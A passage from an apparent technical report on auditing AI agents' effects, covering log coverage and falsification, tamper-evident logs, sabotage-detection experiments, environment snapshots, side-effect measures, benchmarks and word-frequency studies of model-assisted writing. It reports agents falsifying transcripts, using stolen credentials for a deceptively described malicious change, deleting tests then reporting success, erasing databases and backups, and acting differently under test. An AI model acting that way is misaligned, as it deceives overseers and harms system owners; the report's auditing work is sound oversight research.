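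The method was tested by hiding known times one by one and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. The test favoured stretches of transcript with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger. OpenAI also provided the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates agreed to within a few minutes. The estimates are accurate enough to put the stages of an intrusion in order, but too rough to match commands to a victim's log to the second, which is the strong kind of timing evidence.

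At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. False entries make a record less accurate without changing how much it covers. The share of entries that were false was far smaller than 7%, because the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but acknowledged that successful falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

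### How far a sample reaches

The investigators checked 100 messages out of tens of thousands, so chance affected the result. For a share p in a random sample of n items, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 93 out of 100 this gives 88% to 98%. The formula works badly close to 0% or 100%. For 99 out of 100, its upper limit is 101%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids the problem by pulling the estimate slightly towards 50%. With z = 1.96, it is:

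(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This table applies it to the samples from the investigation.

| Sample | Share found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Action found, 93 of 100 messages | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| Author found, 99 of 100 messages | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |
| Author found in the early transcripts, 3 of 15 messages | 20% | 7% to 45% |
| OpenAI's repeat of that test, about 300 messages | 25% | 20% to 30% |

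"Well over 95%" is a reasonable interpretation of 99 out of 100, but the sample alone cannot quite rule out 95%. The early result of 3 out of 15 was enough to show that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, but not whether they contained 10% or 40% of it.

These intervals account only for sampling error. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly for who wrote the same 15 messages and found six authors instead of three. A wider interval would not correct for a careless search, because the error would remain however many messages the auditor sampled.

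Sometimes an auditor checks a sample and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all entries is false, the chance that n random entries contain no false one is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of approximately:

p ≤ 3 / n

An auditor who checks 300 random log entries against the disk and finds none false can be 95% confident that at most 1% of all entries in the log are false. In a log of a million entries, up to 10,000 could still be false.

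The limit assumes that the auditor would recognise every false entry in the sample. If the check catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3 / (n × s). If it catches half, the limit for the 300 clean entries is 2%. If s is unknown, as it was for the subtle falsification that the investigators looked for in the transcripts, finding nothing gives no numerical limit.

The entries also have to be a random sample of the whole log. An auditor who reads every entry from a few runs learns far less than one who reads the same number of entries drawn from the whole log, because problems tend to cluster in a few runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, all 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of the 122 runs. An auditor who picked 20 runs at random and read them in full would have had about a 15% chance of picking none of those 10.

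### When two records miss the same things

With two records of the same activity, an auditor can estimate how many actions neither contains. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and look at how many fish in a later catch have marks. For records A and B, the formula is:

estimated total = (entries in A × entries in B) / entries in both

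Suppose an agent's log lists 80 actions, a network monitor lists 50, and 40 appear in both. The log contains 40 of the 50 actions on the monitor's list, or 80%. If those 50 are typical, the log should also contain about 80% of all the agent's actions, which puts the total at about 100. The two records list 90 actions between them, so about ten are missing from both.

The calculation works only if an action's presence in one record does not affect its chance of being in the other. Suppose the agent took another 100 actions through a channel that neither the log nor the monitor covers. The counts of 80, 50 and 40 stay the same, so the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 200. The large overlap between the two records does not rule out such missing actions, because it reflects only the channels that both records cover.

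Dependence can also make the estimate too high. This happens if the monitor starts only when the main log fails, because the two will then have few entries in common. The estimate will also be too high if an auditor fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same action. With eight missed matches in the example, the overlap falls from 40 to 32 and the estimate rises from 100 to 125.

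Tracing messages from the board to the transcripts relies on the same reasoning and has the same weakness. The sampled messages take the monitor's place, and the share of them found in the transcripts estimates the transcripts' coverage. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts because they mentioned the board, so an agent that never used the board would have been missing from both. The 90% therefore doesn't measure how much of the agents' overall activity the transcripts cover. A better second record would be one made by a different kind of system that somebody else owns, such as the victim's server log.

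### What a tamper-evident log can prove

A tamper-evident log reveals later changes to its entries. The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old ones. This depends on the storage system working correctly, though cryptography can make the evidence less dependent on it.

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data. Any change to the data gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 5, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 6. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so someone outside the system has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint.

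*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a way to do this cheaply. The recorder combines the fingerprints of a batch of entries in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint is left. It publishes that fingerprint on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot change it. To prove that one entry belonged to a batch of 1,024, the operator reveals ten other fingerprints and can keep the remaining entries private. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different histories to different readers, with no false alarms. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries cost $2.30.

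These methods prove only that the entries have not changed since a certain moment. An operator who signs an old, unprotected log today protects it from today onwards, but as Nian and colleagues point out, someone may have altered it before the signature. The paper on *Agent Flight Recorder* gives a similar caution about entries written after an intruder has taken over the computer. If the recorder publishes a fingerprint every hour and the intruder arrives at 14:30, the intruder may also be able to rewrite the entries made since 14:00, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

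An unaltered log may also omit an action. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all of them do. If someone deletes entry 57, the numbering jumps from 56 to 58, but an action that bypassed the recorder never received a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

How much a log covers depends more on where the recorder sits than on the cryptography. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway recorded an email that was missing from the agent's signed log. The auditor still has to look for routes around the recorder, wherever it sits.

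### How well people read records

Good coverage and fidelity are of little use if nobody recognises the important entries. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a human researcher playing a treacherous AI system. The researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments as well as possible, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with hidden flaws meant to change the main conclusion.

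Twenty-five people performed 104 audits. In each audit, one person spent 90 minutes on one project, knowing it had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor had the final report, the code, the results, a log of file changes and typed commands, and two audits that an AI model had already written. Auditors could also use AI assistants and rerun experiments. The log omitted the researcher's conversations with coding assistants, but was otherwise so extensive that the experiment mainly tested how well auditors could search the records.

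The auditors rated how likely it was that each project had been sabotaged. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.59, which is the chance that a random audit of a sabotaged project has a higher rating than a random audit of an honest one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The 95% interval ran from 0.37 to 0.77, so the auditors may have done no better than guessing. They had scored 0.51 after half an hour, but the improvement was too uncertain to show that more time would help.

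If an operator treated every rating of at least 54% as an alarm, the alarm would go off for 51% of the audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of the audits of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That is weaker evidence than the coincidence in time in the earlier breach example, which had a ratio of 2. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the audits with a rating above 50% would concern a sabotaged project, and the rest would be false alarms.

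Auditors also had five guesses at how the researcher had sabotaged the project. The 12 projects contained 33 separate flaws, and auditors had 155 opportunities to identify one. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of cases and partly identified it in another 9%. Finding one flaw did not lead them to the others. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but nobody found the two other major flaws.

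A second auditor helps, but evidently tends to find the same flaws as the first and miss the same ones. The average score for identifying flaws, with half credit for partial answers, was 21.9% for one audit and 33.9% for the better answer of two. If each audit had an independent chance of finding each flaw, the second figure would be about 39%. This overlap is also why capture-recapture fails. For 16 of the 33 flaws, none of the human audits made even a partial identification.

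An auditor of effects may do better than the auditors in the experiment, who did not know whether anything was wrong. An auditor who finds a folder missing knows roughly what to look for. The experiment's auditors also had to separate deliberate flaws from honest mistakes, which an auditor who only wants to establish what happened does not need to do. All the flaws came from a single researcher, and some of the auditors had little experience of AI safety research. But the researcher had to sabotage every project, and someone with a choice could pick the projects where sabotage is easiest to hide. Neither people nor AI models found any flaw in the three projects that the researcher had rated hardest to audit.

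### AI systems as analysts

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same projects to AI models, which could not rerun experiments. Two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored higher than the human auditors.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% |
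| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% |

The models probably identify flaws more often than people do, but the experiment was small, and the 95% intervals for the models' lead all include zero. The models still miss most flaws. Each of the two models fully identified a flaw that no person had even partly identified, and people fully identified one that every model had missed.

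In the investigation at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had little choice but to use AI analysts, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). The analysts, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, used about $400,000 worth of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but the transcripts and the analysts' reports were both hard to follow, so they often had to rely on the analysts' findings without verifying them.

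Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart it prepared, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The investigators believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, although nobody could have read that much material in six days.

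Other errors consistently favoured the agents under investigation. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

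The results also depended on what the investigators searched for. An early search for deception did not reveal the falsified entries. The investigators found some in follow-up work and then ran a search for tampering, which led to the 96 transcripts. Even that search missed cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

An auditor can measure such misses by planting known examples in a copy of the records and counting how many the analyst finds. Suppose the analyst found 80% of the planted examples, and real ones were equally easy to spot. From the 96 transcripts, the auditor would then estimate a true number of about 96 / 0.8 = 120, or 9% of the total. If the real falsifications were harder to spot than the planted ones, the true number would be higher.

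## Comparing the environment with and without the system

An auditor can also look for effects without using the system's records, by comparing the environment before and after a run. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to fix how a program reads dates. The agent fixes the bug, deletes two failing tests from another part of the project, and reports "all tests pass now" without mentioning the deletion. The statement is true, but comparing the project's files before and after the run would show that the two tests are gone.

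The environment would have changed a little even without the agent. The auditor therefore captures the environment's state before and after the run, subtracts the changes that occur with no agent present, and examines what remains.

### Capturing the state

The auditor can calculate a hash (the short fingerprint from the last section) of every file before and after the run, then compare the hashes. For databases, *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies the tables before and after the run, then lists the new rows, the missing rows, and the rows that kept their identifier but changed in content.

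Comparing fingerprints is more reliable than searching for commands that look as if they change files. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) tried such a search on constructed examples. The search missed an ordinary copy command and a short Python script that each changed a program, and it flagged a command that rewrote a file with identical contents. Another command ended with an error but still changed the file.

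The auditor also has to capture more than the code. Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's code, does not track databases or running services. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), agents took over a half-finished task that depended on a database. They failed all five attempts when they started from the saved code changes alone, but succeeded in four of five when they started from a full copy of the machine. An auditor who compared only the code would have missed any change to that database. *Planarian* (2026), a system for undoing agents' mistakes, therefore treats both local and remote state as things to manage.

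Measuring the state can change it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring program reset the database to replay the correct solution and never restored the agent's version, so a separate program that read the database afterwards graded the correct solution. An agent could pass by saying goodbye without changing anything. Forensic investigators call the relevant property integrity. According to *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing* (2025), a snapshot has integrity with respect to a given moment if nothing in the storage changed between that moment and the copying. A looser version allows changes as long as the snapshot still contains the values from that moment.

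Comparing only the environment's start and end states misses anything the agent changed and then changed back. More frequent snapshots can catch some of these changes. The file system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) takes a snapshot after each command by default and lists that command's net changes. If the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, the abandoned changes stay in the history, where an auditor can find them.

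### Subtracting what happens anyway

To estimate the background change, the auditor needs control runs, which are the same except that the agent does nothing. In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The auditor makes a copy of the shop's system with simulated orders and restores it to the same state before each run. The auditor does five one-hour runs without the agent, then a sixth with it.

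| Database table (invented) | Rows changed in the five control runs | Control average | Rows changed with the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job log | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Search index | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stock levels | 3, 5, 4, 6, 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Exchange rates | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Customers | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 10, 13, 11, 13, 9 | 11.2 | 29 | 17.8 |

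The 12 customer rows are the work that the shop requested. The stock levels need more thought, because they vary from run to run. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, a new run without the agent should fall within this range 95% of the time:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of control runs, s is their standard deviation (a measure of spread), and t is a factor from a standard table that allows for the small number of runs. With n = 5, s = 1.58 and t = 2.78, the range is 4 ± 4.8. Its upper end is 8.8, so nine changes are just outside it. The agent's log would list only the merges, but the auditor finds from the individual rows that merging two customers also cancelled their duplicate orders, after which the shop's software returned the goods to stock.

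The exchange rates changed once with the agent, but they also changed in one of the five control runs, so this is weak evidence that the agent caused the change. The auditor could run the agent five more times. If the rates change by themselves in 20% of runs, the chance of that happening in all five is 0.03%.

A table that never changed in five control runs could still change by itself in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs). If the auditor compares 100 tables, about five will fall outside their ranges by chance. Comparing totals is not enough, because in the office example the agent could have altered one of the six entries in the job log without changing the number of entries.

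The control runs also have to match the real one. *Spike-Killer* (2026) reports on a Windows computer that its owner cleaned up with help from a language model. The number of running processes fell from 318 to 221, and available memory rose by 7.69 GB. The first measurement came after 46 hours of use and the second about eight minutes after a restart, so the paper attributes the change to the clean-up and the restart together. A control run would have restarted the computer without cleaning it up.

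### Three baselines

The shop's control runs use one of three baselines that researchers distinguish in work on side effects, which are changes a task does not require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the baselines with agents that move around small grids.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which needs only one earlier snapshot. This baseline counts changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the system. In the shop, it would attribute all 29 changed rows to the agent, although about 11 change in an ordinary hour. It also misses changes that the agent prevented. If the agent had stopped the job log from growing, the log would look the same as at the start. In one of the grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state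 has a reason to take the dish off the belt so that the customer cannot eat it.

An auditor who uses inaction from the start as the baseline compares the actual state with the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing for the whole run. This fits this report's definition of an effect, but comparing only the final states can hide what happened during the run. In another grid, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for the difference as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An auditor who looked only at the end would find a broken vase in both cases and conclude that the agent had no effect.

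The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with skipping just that action. It helps connect a change to a particular step, but it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a safe vase on the belt. Right after that step, the vase is intact whether or not the agent moved it. By the time it breaks, it is already on the belt in the baseline too, so the breakage seems like it would have happened anyway. The auditor can catch this by letting both versions of the world run on without further action and comparing them later. If the auditor compares them only once, any effect after that point will still be missed.

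Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no damage compared with that baseline. An auditor would do better to compare such a system with a competent driver.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Counting changed rows gives a new timestamp the same weight as a deleted customer record. Two well-known formal measures depend instead on what is still possible after the change.

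Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the current state, and s′ is the baseline state.
- S is the set of all possible states, |S| is their number, and the sum runs over every state x in S.
- R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. If the shortest route takes N steps, it equals γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, it is 0. (Where chance plays a part, R is the expected value under the best plan.)
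- max(…, 0) means that only losses count.

The other measure comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here a is an action in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Each i is an auxiliary goal, which awards points for being in certain states. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most points the agent could collect by taking action a in state s and then pursuing goal i, with each step's points worth γ times those of the step before. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses both count. Dividing PENALTY by SCALE gives a score that doesn't depend on how many points the goals award.

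Both measures can be calculated for a grid of three squares in a row. A robot stands in the middle, and a vase on the right square breaks if the robot enters it. There are five states, because the robot can be on the left or middle square with the vase intact, or on any square with the vase broken. Nothing changes by itself, so all three baselines are the same for the first step, with the robot in the middle and the vase intact. The calculation uses γ = 0.9.

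| State x | R from the baseline | R after moving right | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left, vase intact | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Right, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Left, vase broken | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, so moving right has a relative reachability score of 1.9 / 5 = 0.38. Moving left scores only about 0.07, because the robot can still reach every state, though some take one step longer.

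Suppose the second measure uses two auxiliary goals. One awards a point for every step that begins with the vase intact, and the other for every step that begins with the robot on the right square. One point per step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Auxiliary goal | Q if the robot stays | Q if it moves right | Q if it moves left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vase intact | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot on the right square | 8.1 | 9 | 7.29 |

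For moving right, PENALTY is |1 − 10| + |9 − 8.1| = 9.9. SCALE is 10 + 8.1 = 18.1, so the score is 9.9 / 18.1, or about 0.55. Moving left scores 0.81 / 18.1, or about 0.04.

Both measures rate the broken vase as far worse than a harmless step, but they treat gains differently. Part of the 0.55 comes from the robot getting closer to the right square, a gain that relative reachability ignores. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes more able to pursue almost any goal. An auditor may also want to count them, because an agent that obtains an administrator's password can do much more than before, even if it has not damaged anything yet.

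### Using a training penalty as a measurement

Researchers designed both measures as penalties for training. In the version by Turner and colleagues, the agent receives:

task reward − λ × PENALTY / SCALE

The weight λ sets how much side effects matter. Suppose the robot earns one point for reaching the right square. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, it would still gain about 0.63 points from the step that breaks the vase. The penalty would exceed the reward only if λ were above about 1.8. The weight also has to be low enough to allow intended changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

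An auditor does not need λ, because the auditor can report the score of 0.55 and judge separately whether the task required the change. Inaction from the start is also a more usable baseline in an audit, because an agent that is not training on the score has no reason to offset its effects to improve it. Agents could have that reason again if the operator later rewarded them for good audit scores.

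The formulas describe what the agent can do, but an auditor usually cares more about what people can do. If an agent deletes a file and cannot restore it, the owner may still have a backup. The scores also depend on how the auditor describes the environment. With γ = 1, the same broken vase has a relative reachability score of 0.40 in a corridor of three squares and 0.47 in a corridor of ten. Scores for two systems are therefore comparable only if the auditor used the same description for both.

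Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact measure is impractical beyond small grids because it requires computing reachability between every pair of states. A folder of 1,000 files, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states. Auxiliary goals are easier to adapt. In one of Turner and colleagues' grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent the side effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any suitable scoring function and adjusts λ during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

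An auditor could adapt the idea by listing 50 things that people or accounts may be able to do, such as run the payroll or restore last week's backup, and testing each one on copies of the environment with and without the agent's changes. If three of these abilities were lost and the agent's account could newly open the salary file, four of the 50 would have changed, giving a score of 0.08. The test would miss changes to any ability not on the list.

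### Benchmarks that check for collateral changes

Benchmark designers control the whole environment, so they can build the comparison into their tests. An early example is AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues released in 2024. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail and Amazon, with data for about 100 fictional users. It has 750 tasks, and hand-written tests check the final state of the database. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that these tests also check for unexpected changes.

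Pysklo and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their 224 tasks, which use copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. A model fails a task if it makes any change that the task's designers did not expect, except to fields they chose to ignore, such as timestamps. The best of nine models passed 76% of the time when tested without instructions for the services. The failures include both unfinished tasks and unrequested changes, so the pass rate does not measure how common unrequested changes are.

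*Task Success Is Not Enough* reports task success and unauthorised changes separately. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of authorised changes. An agent makes an unauthorised change if, for instance, it cancels a whole series of meetings when the user asked it to cancel only one. SABENCH's weakness for auditing is that it reconstructs the final state by replaying the tool calls in the transcript, so it would miss a change that the transcript omits.

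Two other benchmarks test programming agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines file fingerprints with logs of commands and other actions. In one of its 500 scenarios, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of some production passwords. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the files after each run with the original project, excluding cache files. For certain files, the researchers check by hand whether the agent changed them intentionally or only as a side effect of running a program.

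| Benchmark | What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|---:|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Unauthorised changes, all runs | 15.2% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Unauthorised changes, successful runs with an unambiguous request | 4.1% |
| Qu and colleagues | Out-of-scope actions, by agent and model | 0.2% to 27.7% |
| Do and colleagues | Unrequested deletions by two agents, file-management tasks | 8% to 24% |
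| Do and colleagues | Unrequested deletions by the same agents, code-writing tasks | 0% to 0.5% |

These rates do not estimate what happens in ordinary use. SABENCH counts any change as a violation if the request was ambiguous and the agent did not first ask what the user meant. Such violations occurred in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks and account for much of the 15.2%. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted careless agent fell into more traps than a cautious one, so every scenario contains at least one trap. Some of the file-management tasks require the agent to delete something, which gives it more opportunities to delete the wrong thing.

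In tests by Qu and colleagues, the software around the model greatly affected how often it took out-of-scope actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took them in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, but in only 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, an agent program that asks before it continues. An auditor should therefore test the model in the agent program that the operator uses.

An unrequested change may still be welcome. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) classified the extra edits that agents made while fixing software bugs. Of these, 61% were to test files and 21% were to the code itself. A reviewer might welcome many of the test edits. The harm a change does can also depend on where it is made. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SABER* that resetting a database is routine during development but can be catastrophic in a live service.

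### Where the comparison breaks down

An auditor cannot take a snapshot of the whole internet. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main effects were on servers that OpenAI could not have copied in advance. Simulated services keep the changes in one place, but they leave out some of what the real services would do. Pysklo and colleagues, for example, omit notifications because the agent cannot see them, yet an email telling forty people that their meeting is cancelled may be the most important effect to an auditor. A comparison also misses copied information, because reading data does not change it, so Qu and colleagues log certain sensitive reads separately. For outside services, the auditor can record which ones the agent contacted and ask their owners what changed.

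People cannot be restored to an earlier state either. A colleague who replied to the agent's email in one run will remember it in the next. People also react to what the agent does, and whether those reactions count as effects depends on the baseline. In the earlier office example, an accountant repaired a link that the agent's renaming had broken. The repair counts as an effect if the baseline is inaction from the start, but a stepwise inaction baseline can miss it, because the link was already broken in that baseline when the accountant arrived. The nightly coin toss described earlier avoids the need to repeat a run with the same person, but it gives only an average effect.

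Repeating a run on a live system is dangerous because the agent may take irreversible actions. Qu and colleagues cite an agent from the company Replit that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and another that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026. The second agent also erased the backup, which was on the same storage volume. An audit snapshot stored on that volume would have been lost too. The auditor should keep the snapshot where the agent cannot reach it, and repeat risky runs only on a copy of the system.

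A copy is useful only if the system behaves there as it does in real use. Qu and colleagues found that the wording of a test can greatly affect an agent's behaviour. They gave Claude Code, running the model GLM-4.6, 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. The agent took out-of-scope actions in none of the runs with that statement and in 17.1% of those without it. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied in other ways. The agent may have just followed clearer instructions, so this is not evidence that it recognised a test. But a tester who writes more careful requests than real users do could still greatly underestimate how often the agent takes out-of-scope actions.

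A system that recognises a test could behave well on every test copy and differently in real use. More control runs would not reveal this, because they improve only the estimate of background change. The auditor would have to compare the test results with snapshots from a random sample of real runs. If unrequested changes appeared in 1% of test runs but 5% of real ones, the auditor would have reason to distrust the test, although harder tasks or vaguer requests in real use could also explain the gap.

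## Measuring effects spread over a population

Some effects of AI systems become visible only in totals and averages. A language model that edits the summary of a medical paper may replace "examines" with "delves into". Comparing the text before and after would reveal the change, but it would seem unimportant. If models edit hundreds of thousands of papers like this, the language of the whole field changes. Similarly, pricing software may add a cent to the price of a litre of petrol, or a social network may show each user slightly angrier posts. The auditor often has no records from the systems involved, because the records belong to thousands of separate users or to a company that doesn't share them.

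An auditor cannot rerun a country's petrol market to see what would have happened without the software. The auditor has to estimate this from earlier years, from similar people or firms that did not use the software, or from an experiment.

### Surplus words in medical abstracts

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for traces of language models in 15.1 million abstracts (the summaries at the start of scientific papers) from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare the deaths in a pandemic with the number that earlier years would lead one to expect. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained it and compared the share in 2024 with a projection:

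projected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

If a word became less common between 2021 and 2022, they used its 2022 share as the projection. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could already have affected abstracts from 2023, so they left that year out.

Suppose a word appeared in 10% of abstracts in 2021 and 11% in 2022. The projection for 2024 is 13%. If the word appeared in 18% that year, the surplus is five percentage points. The real surplus for "potential" was 5.2 points, so Kobak and colleagues infer that at least 5.2% of the abstracts had been through a language model. The share of abstracts with "delves" was 28 times its projection, but the word is so rare that its surplus in percentage points was small.

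A group of words gives a higher figure than a single word, because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the group. The surplus was 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rarer words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". The study uses the average, 13.5%, as its lower bound for the share of 2024 abstracts written with help from models. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so models helped to write at least 200,000 of them.

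Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so the researchers repeated the calculation for earlier years. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its projection by more than one percentage point. Some words did during the COVID pandemic, but almost all of these named a subject, such as "respiratory". The surplus words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, which a new research topic would not explain. The calculation cannot rule out a sudden change of fashion among human authors, but the timing and the kind of words make language models a much better explanation.

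### From a lower bound to an estimate

Two of the same researchers and a colleague later refined the method. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, treat the literature as a mixture:

observed share = (1 − β) × human share + β × model share

Here β is the proportion of texts that somebody wrote with a model's help. The human share is how often a word would appear in texts without such help, and the model share is how often it appears in texts with it. Solving for β gives:

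β = (observed share − human share) / (model share − human share)

The projection gives the human share, but nobody knows the model share. Since the model share cannot exceed 1, setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible value of β. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of freely available papers, against a projected 33%. The simple surplus is 17 percentage points, and the improved lower bound is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. If 80% of model-assisted abstracts contained the word, β would be 0.17 / 0.47, or 36%.

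With a large enough group of words, nearly every model-assisted text should contain at least one, so the model share is close to 1 and the lower bound is close to β. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore treat their highest reliable bound as an estimate. For December 2025, it was 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. The full-paper figure includes papers in which a model helped with only one part. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

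The researchers tested the procedure on artificial data with known values of β, and its estimates were always within two percentage points. But they also gave it the correct human word frequencies. With real papers, the procedure has to project those frequencies three years beyond the last unaffected data, and a small error in the projection can change the estimate a lot. In one of the study's comparisons, 95% of papers from 2025 contained at least one of the chosen words. If 84% would have contained one anyway, the formula gives 0.11 / 0.16, or 69%, but if 88% would have, it gives 58%.

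The human share could have drifted in either direction, because some people pick up words the models use often and others avoid them. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which tendency is stronger, but expect both to be smaller than the direct effect of editing. Surveys offer some support for this expectation. In one from mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used a model to help them write.

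Differences between groups are harder to interpret. The 2025 estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English as a first language and 72% for the others. Authors who are less confident in English have more reason to use a model. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at removing words that sound unnatural.

Both studies measure all use of language models, disclosed or not. To estimate undisclosed use, an auditor would have to subtract the papers that acknowledge using a model. The figures also don't show which abstracts a model edited.

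### Petrol stations that changed their habits

In some markets an auditor can work out which firms use a system even if the firms have not announced it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, or when, so they looked for structural breaks, which are dates when a station's pricing behaviour changes abruptly and stays changed. For example, a station that used to change its price four times a day might start changing it ten times.

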